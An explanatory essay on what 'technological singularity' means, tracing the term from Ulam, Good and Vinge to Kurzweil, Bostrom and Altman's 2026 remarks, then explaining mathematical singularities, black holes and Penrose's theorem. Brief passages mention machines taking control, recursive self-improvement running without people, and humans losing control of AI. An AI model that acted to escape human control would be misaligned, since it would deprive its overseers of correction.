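# The technological singularity: what the word means and how far the comparison with a black hole holds

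## Where the word came from and the claims it covers

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future event or threshold at which minds more capable than human ones emerge and the world starts to change so quickly or deeply that present expectations no longer apply. Most writers who use the phrase have artificial intelligence (AI) in mind, and most shorten it to "the singularity". They took the word from mathematics and physics, where a singularity is, roughly, a place where a quantity becomes infinite or a description breaks down. The most famous example lies at the centre of a black hole, according to general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Proposed dates for the technological singularity range from the early 2000s to the 2040s, and the people who propose them are often dating different things.

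A superintelligence is an AI or other mind that far surpasses people in nearly all intellectual work. A system that outdid the best physicists, programmers, negotiators and novelists at their own jobs would qualify, but a chess program does not, however well it plays. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the next round of research. If this makes capability escalate rapidly from round to round, the result is an intelligence explosion.

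Recursive self-improvement, an intelligence explosion and superintelligence are distinct, and much of the confusion over the singularity comes from treating them as one idea. Recursive self-improvement could go on for years without causing an explosion if each round yielded less than the one before. Human engineers could, in principle, build a superintelligence without help from earlier machines. An intelligence explosion could also stall before it reached superintelligence.

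### From Ulam's tribute to Kurzweil's book

The idea of runaway technological progress is older than the computer. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces it to the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 derived a general "Law of Acceleration" from the rate at which coal extraction doubled. Adams later extended the law to human thought and expected progress to resemble a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest. His reasoning did not involve thinking machines. Singularity Weblog's *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* reprints a passage from a 1951 paper in which Alan Turing, the British computing pioneer, expected machines to surpass human powers soon after they began to think, and eventually to take control. Neither Adams nor Turing used the word "singularity" for what he predicted.

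The word comes from the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. In 1958 the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society* published *John von Neumann*, Ulam's tribute to his friend, a founder of modern computing who had died the year before. In it, Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and the changes it brought to human life. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

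Later writing relies heavily on this one sentence, probably too heavily. It is Ulam's paraphrase of a private conversation, and von Neumann was no longer alive to correct it. In a letter sent with the draft, now in the archives of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, Ulam explained that he had written the piece in haste to meet a deadline. The sentence also does not mention intelligent machines. Nor does a superior mind play any part in the crisis von Neumann himself described in *Can we survive technology*, a 1955 essay for the magazine *Fortune*. He attributed that crisis to a world that had become too small and too badly organised for its technology.

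The idea of a superior mind comes from a 1965 paper by the British mathematician I. J. Good. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) quotes its central passage next to Ulam's recollection. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argues, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself. He concludes that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, that human intelligence would fall far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make.

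Good added a condition that shorter quotations tend to omit, which is that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He also thought it more probable than not that somebody would build one within the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, but his argument does not depend on it. The argument is weakest where Good says that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. His definition guarantees that the machine can improve on human designs, but not that the improvements would be large enough or come quickly enough to cause an explosion. Good did not use the word "singularity" and did not need it, since he was describing a cause (machines that design machines) and its expected effect.

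Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, applied the word "singularity" to machine intelligence. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists an opinion column in the January 1983 issue of *Omni*, a popular science magazine, as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". Vinge wrote in the column that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own and that the world after this transition would be beyond human understanding. The column also introduced the comparison with a black hole, likening the transition to the tangled space-time at its centre, which nobody can see through. Fisher and Severini point out that Vinge was surer the event would come than of the technical route to it, which he thought unpredictable and unimportant.

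Ten years later he set out the case at length at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) names four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise: computers might reach it, large networks together with their users might "wake up", people might be joined so closely to their computers that the two together count as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. The first three depend on better computer hardware, which had improved steadily for decades, so he expected such intelligence within thirty years. To avoid the charge of setting a date that always stays thirty years off, he added that an arrival before 2005 or after 2030 would surprise him.

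Vinge argued that once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, progress will speed up and will itself produce still greater intelligence, on a shorter timescale. He compared this with evolution. Animals adapt to problems about as fast as natural selection allows, because each variation has to be tested in the real world. People can run the tests in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such tests at far higher speed would differ from people as much as people differ from other animals. Vinge called this event a singularity because, he wrote, it is a point where "our old models must be discarded".

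He also distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. A weakly superhuman mind is equivalent to a human mind but runs faster, while a strongly superhuman mind is qualitatively better. To show the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind, sped up until it had lived a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. Much of the speculation he had seen assumed the weak kind, but he thought considering the strong kind would produce the best guesses about life after the singularity.

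Vinge quoted Ulam and remarked that von Neumann seemed to have had normal progress in mind, whereas he himself considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity. Without it, he thought, there would be only a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorbed. In an interview with Kevin Kelly around the same time, preserved by Elon University, he gave a different reason for the name, saying that things are completely unknowable beyond that point. So even for Vinge, who made the term popular, the event (a greater mind appears) is separate from the reason for its name (people cannot see past it). Such a mind could conceivably appear while people could still see past that point quite well.

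In the best-known book on the subject, *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the American inventor Ray Kurzweil keeps the word but changes much of its meaning. Fisher and Severini describe his singularity as the fusion of human and artificial intelligence, due in the mid-2040s; the forum LessWrong gives the year as 2045. Kurzweil gets the date by extending long-run curves of technological progress. He expects intelligence to spread out from Earth later and reorganise the universe's matter and energy for the best possible computation. This is a fairly detailed forecast of what follows the singularity, although Vinge chose the word because he thought such forecasts were impossible.

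### Three claims under one name

By the late 1990s the trouble was plain to the people most interested. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson tried to get Vinge's idea a proper examination. Hanson, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, reports that he invited 34 people to comment; thirteen did, Vinge replied, and two weeks of open argument followed in September on the Extropians email list, a meeting place for enthusiasts of radical technology. The most useful contribution came from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at the start of his career. Bostrom held that different authors, and sometimes a single author on different occasions, had used "the singularity" for at least three distinct things, and he named and defined them:

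- Verticality: a point in time at which the speed of technological development becomes extremely great.
- Superintelligence: the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence.
- Unpredictability, or the "prediction horizon": a point in time beyond which people can predict nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics.

"Extremely great" does not specify a number, so two people can accept Verticality and disagree by a factor of a thousand about what they have accepted. Bostrom's version of Superintelligence covers only artificial minds, and two of Vinge's four routes (joining a person to a computer and improving the brain) would not obviously satisfy it. Unpredictability is by far the most demanding claim. Bostrom stressed that it means people cannot get knowledge about the world after the singularity at all, not just that they happen to have little. In that case, nobody would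 have any reason to try to steer the event, because they could not tell which actions help.

Bostrom thought Vinge believed all three claims, and asked him what it would mean if Verticality and Superintelligence came true but Unpredictability failed. Would there have been no singularity, or would there have been one and Vinge was wrong about its nature? Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but worth clearing up so that people did not misunderstand one another. He regretted that some had made Unpredictability part of the definition. A year earlier, Bostrom (1997) had written on the same list that if the singularity is by definition the point past which prediction becomes meaningless, then it is relative to the observer. It would not occur for anyone who found a way to make a meaningful prediction, even if everything else, from accelerating change to exploding computing power, went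 just as Vinge described.

In his replies, Vinge reduced the idea to two claims, that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. He considered what Bostrom called Verticality only a plausible side effect of creating superintelligence. He also granted that nothing need become infinite, and that the case for being able to understand superhuman minds had come to look stronger to him. This only partly answers Bostrom. A superintelligence that changed the world slowly would still have counted as Vinge's singularity, but it is less clear whether a fully understandable one would have, because "less understandable" is a matter of degree. Hanson (1998) ended the exchange in some exasperation, concluding that Vinge seemed to mean just that big changes will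 come when superhumans do, and that his dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast were not part of the concept. This seems a fair reading of Vinge's position by then, though not of the 1993 paper, in which he argues at some length that change would be fast.

Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher who also took part, had his own list of three meanings, which the Australian writer Damien Broderick passed on in his comment. They were the Transcension, in which people turn into something altogether different and unknowable; the Inflexion Point, at which the S-shaped curve of progress stops getting steeper and begins to level off; and the Wall, or Prediction Horizon, after which events become too strange to predict or follow. If the singularity is the Inflexion Point, it is the moment when acceleration ends, which is nearly the reverse of what Ulam reported.

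In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who had also commented on Vinge in 1998, sorted the field again in a short essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog. He divided it into schools of thought and gave each a modest core claim and a bolder strong claim.

The core claim of Kurzweil's school, Accelerating Change, is that technological change produces further change, so it speeds up and the recent past is a poor guide to how much to expect. Its strong claim is that this change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so one can predict with fair precision when a given technology will arrive. The core claim of Vinge's school, Event Horizon, is that technology will shortly improve on human intelligence, which has produced all progress so far, and that the resulting future will be different in kind and far weirder than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that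 knowing what a smarter mind would do requires being that smart yourself, so the future after its creation is absolutely unpredictable. The core claim of the Intelligence Explosion school, which includes Good and Yudkowsky himself, is that intelligence produces technology that can improve intelligence, creating a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that this loop resembles a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement triggering, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, until superintelligence arrives and the process reaches physical limits.

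Yudkowsky observed that the three core claims support each other, while the strong claims tend to contradict each other. His example is someone who uses Moore's law to predict what computers will be like in 2099, after smarter-than-human AI has arrived. Moore's law is the pattern, which held for decades, of the number of transistors on a chip doubling about every two years. The forecast contradicts the strong Event Horizon claim because it requires knowing what a world of greater minds will do. It also contradicts the strong Intelligence Explosion claim, because once those minds design the chips, progress should be faster than Moore's law predicts. The strong Intelligence Explosion and Event Horizon claims also contradict each other, though Yudkowsky did not spell this out. Saying that capability will surge until it reaches physical limits is a prediction about a period that, on the strong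 Event Horizon view, cannot be predicted.

Set side by side, the lists match only in part.

| Bostrom's claim | Nearest school in Yudkowsky | Nearest version in Sandberg's list of three |
|---|---|---|
| Verticality | Accelerating Change, although a smooth exponential need not bring extreme speed at any particular time | None; the Inflexion Point marks the end of acceleration |
| Superintelligence | Intelligence Explosion, which adds a mechanism | Transcension, which adds that people themselves change |
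| Unpredictability | Event Horizon, in its strong form | The Wall, or Prediction Horizon |

By 2009 Sandberg had found nine meanings in the literature. Besides those already described, they include a shift to a new form of organisation (in the way that single cells once gave rise to many-celled animals), a crisis caused by growing complexity, and progress that becomes infinite in a finite time. The last is the closest to the mathematical meaning, and Sandberg noted that few people, if any, think it plausible. He thought the word had done some harm, because critics could assume that the technological singularity must involve a mathematical one and then dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. The main groups he saw among the nine meanings were still roughly the ones Bostrom had identified.

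Yudkowsky added a test to help decide which meanings are worth keeping. A thesis needs premises and a conclusion, and many proposed definitions of the singularity have only a label. One definition is the moment when technological development is fastest. Such a moment may well exist, but the definition implies nothing about what causes it or what comes next. Bostrom's three claims are not full theses in this sense either, but each could be found true or false, so they are the better standard.

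### Each claim without the others

If the three claims always stood or fell together, separating them would be pedantry. Simple cases show that they need not.

Verticality could in principle occur on its own. If engineers perfected a machine that could assemble almost any object atom by atom, and already had a large stock of finished designs that no factory had been able to build, new technologies would appear at an unprecedented rate for some years. No mind would surpass the human mind, and anybody who had read the designs could say roughly what was coming. Bostrom considered a similar world, with molecular manufacturing but no superintelligence. He expected very fast progress by present standards but no singularity, because the designs would not be ready and people would need several years to work them out. That is a reason to doubt that the case would arise, but fast progress is still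 a different thing from greater minds.

Sandberg offers a formal sketch, adapted from Yudkowsky, of Superintelligence on its own. Human intelligence stays constant at X, while machine intelligence grows in a straight line, Y(t) = a + bt, from a starting level a far below X. Y grows at the constant rate b, without accelerating, but it eventually passes X and in time far exceeds it. Onlookers may feel that a sudden leap has occurred, but only because they notice differences near the human level much more than differences below it. If the machines also have to wait for experiments, building permits and deliveries, and their makers know what goals they pursue, then both Verticality and Unpredictability can be false in a world that contains superintelligence.

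Unpredictability is harder to isolate because hardly anything could meet Bostrom's definition of it. A weaker version is enough here, in which forecasts made beforehand are worthless on the questions people care about. If states generally collapsed after a war, it might be impossible to forecast who would govern, what people would believe and how many would be alive fifty years later, even though technology had stopped advancing and the most intelligent minds were human. People may have faced this kind of horizon many times in history without comparing it to a black hole.

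The three claims may still be causally linked. Vinge argues that superintelligence would speed up progress and that both would make the future harder to grasp, and he may be right. But such links have to be argued for, and evidence for one claim isn't necessarily evidence for another. For example, *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) made a case for superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century, based on estimates of the brain's processing power and of how long hardware would take to match it. If every number in the paper were correct, it would support Superintelligence by about 2033, but not the other two claims. Saying that the singularity is coming therefore doesn't specify which evidence to check, since growth statistics are relevant to Verticality, comparisons between machines and the best human workers to Superintelligence, and forecasters' track records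 to Unpredictability.

### Altman in July and December 2026

According to AISafety.info, a website that introduces readers to the risks of advanced AI, people have used the word "singularity" inconsistently, and researchers on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend) no longer use it much. It remains popular outside that field. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, twice made news by using it in the second half of 2026.

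The earlier remark came in a 25 July episode of the podcast *Relentless*. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) quotes him as saying "We're now, like, in the singularity", and adding that this was the moment he and others used to talk about, not very seriously, at the lunch table. *Sam Altman says the singularity is near and AI labs need shared limits* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, in an interview released by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz on 6 December, he agreed with "the SF crowd" that "we are on the eve of the singularity". He seems to have described the singularity as present in July and as still to come in December.

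The reporters had to supply definitions, and these differed. ABC News defines the singularity as the threshold at which the technology can improve itself. Stanciuc defines it as the point where AI-driven change happens faster than people can follow. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, describes a turning point at which AI advances so rapidly that humans can no longer control or understand it, and adds that it has no agreed measurable threshold. The first definition is close to Good's, the second combines Verticality with a mild form of Unpredictability, and the third includes loss of control, which is not among Bostrom's three claims.

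Altman's two statements cannot both be true if they are about superintelligence. In December he described models getting "much smarter than people" as still under way, and he wanted a limit on how far it goes. If superintelligence was still to come in December, nobody was living with it in July. The same reasoning rules out any other event that happens once and is not reversed.

Verticality fails for a similar reason, unless the standard for "extremely fast" changes. Altman did talk in December about AI making discoveries at an "incredible rate", which fits Verticality. But if progress was already extremely fast by some fixed standard in July, it could be about to become so in December only if it had slowed down in between, and he didn't suggest that it had. Since Bostrom's definition sets no number, one can always make both statements true by choosing a lower standard for July than for December.

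A singularity defined by unpredictability is relative to the observer, so it could in principle recede. A forecaster who could not see ahead in July might have learned enough by December to see a little way ahead again, and would then be back before the singularity. Altman's remarks do not fit this story. He would make no confident prediction about 2029 and expected the order of coming inventions to be very unpredictable, but he also called the trend certain and forecast the end of the common cold and a much richer society. He wanted limits on how intelligent models become relative to people so that, as Sanders quotes him, "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future". This implies that he believes the point where prediction fails is still ahead.

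The most charitable way to reconcile Altman's statements is to treat recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a process with stages. In December he spoke of "full RSI" as a button that nobody had yet pushed, and he was not very confident that pushing it would go well for people. He may have meant in July that AI had begun to take part in improving AI, and in December that it was about to do so without people. If so, and if both descriptions were accurate, he was right to say "in" the first time and "on the eve" the second. This reading is a guess, because the link between his July remark and self-improvement is ABC's interpretation, and ABC doesn't quote him making it. The reading also requires "the singularity" to mean the start of the process in July and its completion in December.

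A looser reading, in which the singularity is a period of rapid change, requires no such shift. LessWrong lists this among the term's meanings, and in the December interview Altman asked how people are supposed to "live through" the singularity, as one lives through a war or a decade. People can be in such a period and also just before its fastest change. But a period of accelerating change with no stated speed or beginning would include 1958 as well as 2026, and Ulam and von Neumann would already have been in it when they had their conversation.

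## What singularities and horizons are in mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no value or stops being well behaved. It need not involve an infinity. The absolute value of x, whose graph is a V, has a singularity at x = 0, where its value is 0 but its slope jumps from −1 to 1.

The best-developed theory of singularities concerns functions of a complex variable, whose input z can be any number of the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. An isolated singularity of such a function is removable, a pole, or essential.

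A removable singularity is only a gap in a formula. The expression (sin z)/z has no value at z = 0, where it becomes 0/0. But it approaches 1 as z approaches 0 from any direction, so defining its value at 0 as 1 gives a function that is as smooth there as anywhere else.

A pole is a point where the size of the function grows without limit as one approaches from any direction. The function 1/z has a pole at 0. It equals 10 at z = 0.1 and a million at z = 0.000001. No value assigned at 0 would make the function continuous there, but its behaviour is still orderly. Multiplying by z removes the infinity, and the function has ordinary values on the far side of the pole, such as −10 at z = −0.1.

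An essential singularity is an isolated singularity that is neither removable nor a pole. The standard example is e^(1/z) at z = 0, where the function's behaviour depends on the direction from which z approaches 0. Along the positive numbers it grows without bound, reaching about 22,000 at z = 0.1 and about 3 × 10⁴³ at z = 0.01. Along the negative numbers it shrinks towards 0. Along the imaginary axis its size stays at exactly 1 while its value moves round a circle faster and faster. According to the Casorati–Weierstrass theorem, a function comes arbitrarily close to every complex number within any distance of an essential singularity. Émile Picard later proved that it takes every value infinitely often, with at most one exception. For e^(1/z) the exception is 0. The function equals 5, for example, at z = 1/(ln 5 + 2πik) for every whole number k, and these points approach 0 as k grows.

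The phrase "essential singularity" also appears in Ulam's recollection of von Neumann. Both mathematicians knew the technical meaning, but Ulam's sentence doesn't show that he intended it.

### The two suspicious radii of a black hole

General relativity describes gravity as the curvature of spacetime, the four-dimensional combination of space and time. Its central object is the metric, a formula that turns differences in coordinates (the labels physicists attach to events) into the distances and times that rulers and clocks would measure. In 1916 Karl Schwarzschild published the metric outside a spherical, non-rotating mass M. If R stands for 2GM/c², where G is Newton's gravitational constant and c the speed of light, it reads:

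ds² = (1 − R/r)c²dt² − dr²/(1 − R/r) − r²(dθ² + sin²θ dφ²)

Here t is the time on a faraway clock, r labels the spheres around the mass, and θ and φ are angles like latitude and longitude. R is the Schwarzschild radius. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009) gives it as about 3 km for the Sun and a little under 1 cm for the Earth. Both radii lie deep inside the body, where the formula does not apply. A body that collapses to within R becomes a black hole, and the formula then fails at two values of r. At r = R the coefficient of dt² is zero and the coefficient of dr² is infinite, while at r = 0 the coefficient of dt² is infinite.

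A formula can break down because of the coordinates used, even where spacetime itself has no fault. All the lines of longitude meet at the North Pole, so the pole has no single longitude, but the ice there is like the ice nearby. Geroch (1968), in *What is a Singularity in General Relativity?*, gives the example of planetary orbits, which astronomers sometimes calculate in spherical coordinates. These coordinates give the solar system a "singularity" along a line from the centre of the Sun to a point in the constellation Draco. Geroch attributes such a coordinate singularity to the physicist's choice of coordinates, not to the spacetime.

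To test spacetime itself, physicists calculate a curvature invariant, a number that measures curvature at a point and comes out the same in all coordinates. The simplest one, the Ricci scalar, is no help, because, as *Black Holes beyond General Relativity* (2026) explains, it is zero throughout Schwarzschild's solution. The usual choice is the Kretschmann scalar, a kind of square of the full curvature:

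K = 48G²M²/(c⁴r⁶) = 12R²/r⁶

At r = R this equals 12/R⁴, which is finite, so the singularity there is a coordinate singularity. As r shrinks towards 0, K grows without limit, by a factor of 64 each time r halves. No change of coordinates can remove this divergence, and physicists call r = 0 a curvature singularity. As a function of r, K has a pole there.

The infinity at r = R also disappears in better coordinates. *Lectures on General Theory of Relativity* (2016) replaces t with a coordinate v that stays constant along ingoing light rays. The first two terms of the metric then become (1 − R/r)dv² − 2dv dr, and neither is infinite at r = R.

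With the right coordinates, a few lines of algebra show that r = R is not a real singularity, but experts got this wrong for decades. Landsman (2022), in *Penrose's 1965 singularity theorem*, recounts that Albert Einstein and David Hilbert both thought it was real. Arthur Eddington called it a "magic circle", and others called it a barrier or "the death". Georges Lemaître correctly described it as "fictitious" in 1933, but few people noticed, and Einstein was still calling the metric singular there in 1939. The modern view of r = R as a one-way membrane dates from 1958. Until the 1930s hardly anybody worried about r = 0, partly because no known star was small enough for it to matter.

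K measures the strength of the tidal force, which a traveller could feel. A person falling feet first is weightless, but her feet are nearer the hole than her head and would fall slightly faster if they were separate. This difference in acceleration is the tidal force, and it stretches her. Over a height L it equals 2GML/r³, and K is 12 times the square of 2GM/(c²r³). At r = R the difference is c²L/R². Since R is proportional to the mass, a hole with ten times the mass has a hundredth of the tidal force at r = R. *TensoriaCalc* (2025), a paper on software for such calculations, draws the same conclusion about the curvature.

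Astronomers have measured black holes of more than 40 billion solar masses, according to *Copenhagen Survey on Black Holes and Fundamental Physics* (Chen, Halper and Afshordi, 2025). The table compares a black hole of that mass with one of a single solar mass, for a person 1.8 metres tall who has fallen from far away. One g is the acceleration due to gravity at the Earth's surface.

| | 1 solar mass | 40 billion solar masses |
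|---|---|---|
| Schwarzschild radius R | 3 km | 118 billion km |
| K at r = R | 1.6 × 10⁻¹³ per m⁴ | 6 × 10⁻⁵⁶ per m⁴ |
| Head-to-foot difference at r = R | 1.9 billion g | 0.000000000001 g |
| Time from r = R to r = 0, by her watch | 7 millionths of a second | 3 days |

She would die before reaching R at the small hole, because the difference in gravity between her head and feet already exceeds 10 g about 1,700 km out. At the large hole, the difference at R is nearly half a million times smaller than it is for someone standing on the Earth. It exceeds 10 g only once r drops below 6 million km, in the last tenth of a second of her three-day fall.

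She could not avoid that last tenth of a second by steering. Brook and Stevens (2025) point out in *Penrose's singularity theorem and the Kerr space-time* that inside R, moving into the future means moving to smaller r. So r = 0 is more like a date than a place in the middle of the hole, and with the best possible use of her engines she could put it off for about a week in all. It is also not a point, although popular accounts usually describe it as one. McMaken (2026) argues in *Black hole singularity is a surface not a point* that two people who fall in at the same time from different directions do not meet at r = 0, because they lose all contact with each other well before it.

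### Event horizons

An event horizon is the boundary of a region from which no signal can ever reach distant observers. For Schwarzschild's black hole, it lies at r = R. Signals can still cross the horizon inward, so a person who has fallen in can receive light from outside.

Crossing the horizon looks different to the person falling in and to a distant colleague. Suppose the falling person flashes a lamp at every tick of her watch. The colleague receives the flashes at longer and longer intervals, and their light becomes redder and fainter. No flash from the horizon itself ever reaches the colleague, so the falling person seems to freeze just above it and fade from view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that nothing unusual happens for the falling person. Her watch ticks normally, and the crossing is only the last moment at which a signal from her could get out. A horizon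 can also surround matter of ordinary density, since a couple of hundred million solar masses of liquid water would lie within its own Schwarzschild radius.

She therefore cannot detect the horizon with any instrument. Local measurements reveal the curvature around her, but whether her flash will *ever* escape depends on everything that happens to it afterwards. The encyclopedia calls event horizons "prescient" because where one lies today depends on what falls into the hole later. No influence travels back in time, just as none does when two friends' later choices determine whether yesterday's meeting was their last.

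An observer can be behind an event horizon even in perfectly flat space. If a thin spherical shell with the mass of 40 billion suns were collapsing around someone floating at its centre, her instruments would register nothing, because a spherical shell exerts no gravity on its interior. Light needs about four and a half days to travel from the centre to the radius R. If she sends a signal less than four and a half days before the shell shrinks past R, the shell reaches R before the signal does, and the signal never escapes. During those last days she is already inside the event horizon, but an exact map of the space around her at that moment would not reveal it.

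Many physicists use other definitions of a black hole because nobody knows the whole future of the universe. In *The Many Definitions of a Black Hole*, Curiel finds no agreed definition. Physicists in different fields use definitions that often conflict, although each seems sound for its own purpose.

### What Penrose proved

Schwarzschild's solution is perfectly spherical, and for a long time this was a reason to doubt that real matter would form a singularity at r = 0. In 1939 Robert Oppenheimer and Hartland Snyder calculated that a spherical cloud of dust collapses to a curvature singularity. But every grain in their model falls towards exactly the same centre, so it is not surprising that the dust piles up there. The matter in an irregular, rotating star might miss the centre and fly out again.

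Roger Penrose's 1965 theorem mostly removed this way out. Landsman reprints Penrose's account of how the central idea came to him as he crossed a side road in autumn 1964. He forgot it when the conversation resumed on the other side, and later had to go back through his day to find out why he felt so elated.

The idea was the trapped surface. If an ordinary sphere gives off a flash of light, one front moves outward and grows while another moves inward and shrinks. A trapped surface is a closed surface from which both fronts shrink. Inside a Schwarzschild black hole, every sphere around the centre with r less than R is one. The theorem has three main assumptions:

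1. Spacetime contains a non-compact Cauchy surface, roughly an infinite slice of space that every possible path of light or matter crosses exactly once, so that conditions on the slice determine everything else.
2. Gravity never makes light rays spread apart. If Einstein's equations are correct, this holds as long as energy density is never negative.
3. A trapped surface exists somewhere.

The theorem's conclusion is that at least one light ray's path, followed into the future, ends after a finite length. No time passes along a light ray, so length is measured by a quantity called an affine parameter instead of by time. Brook and Stevens compare such a path with a car journey on a road that stops, where after a certain time there is nowhere further to drive.

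Penrose's proof supposes that every light path can continue for ever, and derives a contradiction. Rays that leave a trapped surface at right angles are converging, and by the second assumption nothing spreads them out again, so neighbouring rays must meet within a finite length. After they meet, the rays no longer run along the edge of the region that the trapped surface can influence. That edge is therefore made of finite stretches of ray, which makes it finite and closed, like the surface of a ball. But an infinite Cauchy surface requires the edge to be infinite, so at least one light path must end after a finite length.

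The conclusion of Penrose's theorem refers to neither infinite curvature nor event horizons. Landsman contrasts this with the theorem's reputation, since Penrose received half of the 2020 Nobel Prize in physics for showing that black hole formation is a robust prediction of general relativity. The theorem also leaves open how a trapped surface forms in the first place. Penrose's 1965 paper lists ways a singularity might still be avoided: energy could be negative somewhere, Einstein's equations could fail, spacetime could continue beyond the part that the model covers, or the concept of spacetime could lose its meaning at very high curvature.

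Brook and Stevens work through a case in which the model stops too soon. A rotating black hole, which the New Zealand mathematician Roy Kerr first described in 1963, has an inner horizon as well as an outer one. They cut the model off at the inner horizon, confirm that it meets all of Penrose's assumptions, and follow a light ray inward by computer. The ray reaches the cut after a finite length, as the theorem requires, but the curvature there is finite. If they extend the model, the ray continues through the inner horizon. But the extended model has no Cauchy surface, so the theorem no longer applies to it.

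Kerr (2023), in *Do Black Holes have Singularities?*, argues that nobody has proved that black holes formed by real bodies contain singularities. He says Penrose and Stephen Hawking showed that some light paths have finite length, then asserted without proof that such paths must end in singularities. As counterexamples, he offers finite light paths through every point of his own solution that approach a horizon and do not end in a singularity.

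Kerr's logic seems right, since a finite path does not by itself imply infinite curvature, but it does not show that real black holes are free of singularities. Brook and Stevens cite calculations suggesting that slight disturbances make the inner horizon unstable, in which case a real collapse might produce a curvature singularity there. McMaken considers this almost certain. However, *Four Attitudes Towards Singularities* (2021) reports a result by Mihalis Dafermos and Jonathan Luk that the spacetime inside a rotating hole does not end at a surface of the kind McMaken describes. What lies deep inside a rotating black hole is still an open question, even within general relativity.

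### The search for a definition

If infinite curvature and incomplete paths don't always occur together, physicists have to decide which one "singularity" means. Geroch's 1968 paper presents the problem as a dialogue between Sagredo and Salviati, two characters borrowed from Galileo, in which Sagredo proposes definitions and Salviati refutes them.

Sagredo starts from electromagnetism, where a singularity is a point at which the field becomes infinite, and suggests calling a spacetime singular if its metric is undefined somewhere. Salviati replies that one can delete the offending points. The remaining spacetime has a well-defined metric everywhere, so Schwarzschild's solution would count as non-singular. In electromagnetism the deletion would be obvious, because the field is defined on a fixed background of space and time. In general relativity the metric is itself the background, so there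 is no larger space in which the deleted points would appear to be missing.

Sagredo settles for calling a spacetime singular if it contains an incomplete geodesic, a path of free fall or of light that stops after a finite length. He can't use an infinite metric as the test, because coordinates can produce one even in empty, flat spacetime. Infinite curvature invariants are a better test, but an invariant might become infinite only along a path that runs off to infinity, where it does no harm. To exclude such cases he needs paths of finite length, and once he has those, the invariants seem unnecessary. His geodesic definition is too broad, because cutting one point out of flat spacetime makes it singular, but Salviati accepts it anyway.

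Geroch then shows that the definition also misses some singular spacetimes. He constructs a spacetime in which every geodesic is complete, so a rocket drifting in free fall could continue forever. By firing its engines, however, the rocket can follow a path that ends after a finite time, even with a limited supply of fuel. Geroch concludes that no available definition is entirely satisfactory.

Later work has mostly added to the list. *Tolerance for Spacetime Singularities* (Earman, 1996) describes four pathologies that physicists call singular: curvature that grows without limit, incomplete paths, points missing from spacetime, and "naked" singularities, which lie outside any event horizon and prevent prediction from initial conditions. Earman doubts that any simple definition covers them all. He also admits that when physicists speak of singularities, "we do not know what we are talking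 about", because they care about singularities that no extension of spacetime could remove but have not agreed how smooth an extension must be to count.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a "semiofficial" definition: a spacetime is singular if it is as large as it can be but contains an incomplete path, one that stops after a finite length. The definition uses a technical measure of length whose physical meaning is obscure. According to the encyclopedia, no known kind of bad curvature is necessary or sufficient for incomplete paths. Some physicists are untroubled by these difficulties and use whichever definition suits the problem, as biologists do with "species".

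A singularity is also not a thing at a location. Every location is a point of spacetime with a well-defined metric, and a path that ended at such a point could be continued through it. The same is true of the Big Bang. In the standard cosmological models, every path followed back in time ends after a finite duration, but no event occurs at time zero. The encyclopedia notes that if cosmologists dated the universe by the logarithm of its age, the beginning would be at minus infinity, and nobody would be tempted to think of it as a moment.

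### A limit of spacetime or of the theory

Many physicists take the infinity at r = 0 as a sign that general relativity stops applying before r reaches 0. Newton's theory similarly gives infinite gravitational energy for two point masses at zero distance, and ray optics gives infinite brightness where rays focus, but nobody believes that either infinity exists in nature. General relativity also leaves out quantum effects, which most physicists expect to dominate once K reaches about 1/ℓ⁴, where ℓ is the Planck length, 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres. For a hole of one solar mass, this happens when r is about 10⁻²² metres, some ten million times smaller than a proton. On this view, the theory may be accurate down to that radius, and the infinity lies just outside the range where the theory can be trusted.

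The physicist Peter Bergmann, who had worked with Einstein, was harsher, holding that a theory which unavoidably involves singularities carries "the seeds of its own destruction". Earman thinks this goes too far. Ernest Rutherford's model of the atom implied that electrons would spiral into the nucleus, and the existence of solid matter refuted it, but no observation conflicts with a singularity inside a black hole. If general relativity keeps outperforming its rivals wherever physicists can test it, he argues, they have some reason to believe it about singularities too. He concedes that few share his tolerance for singularities.

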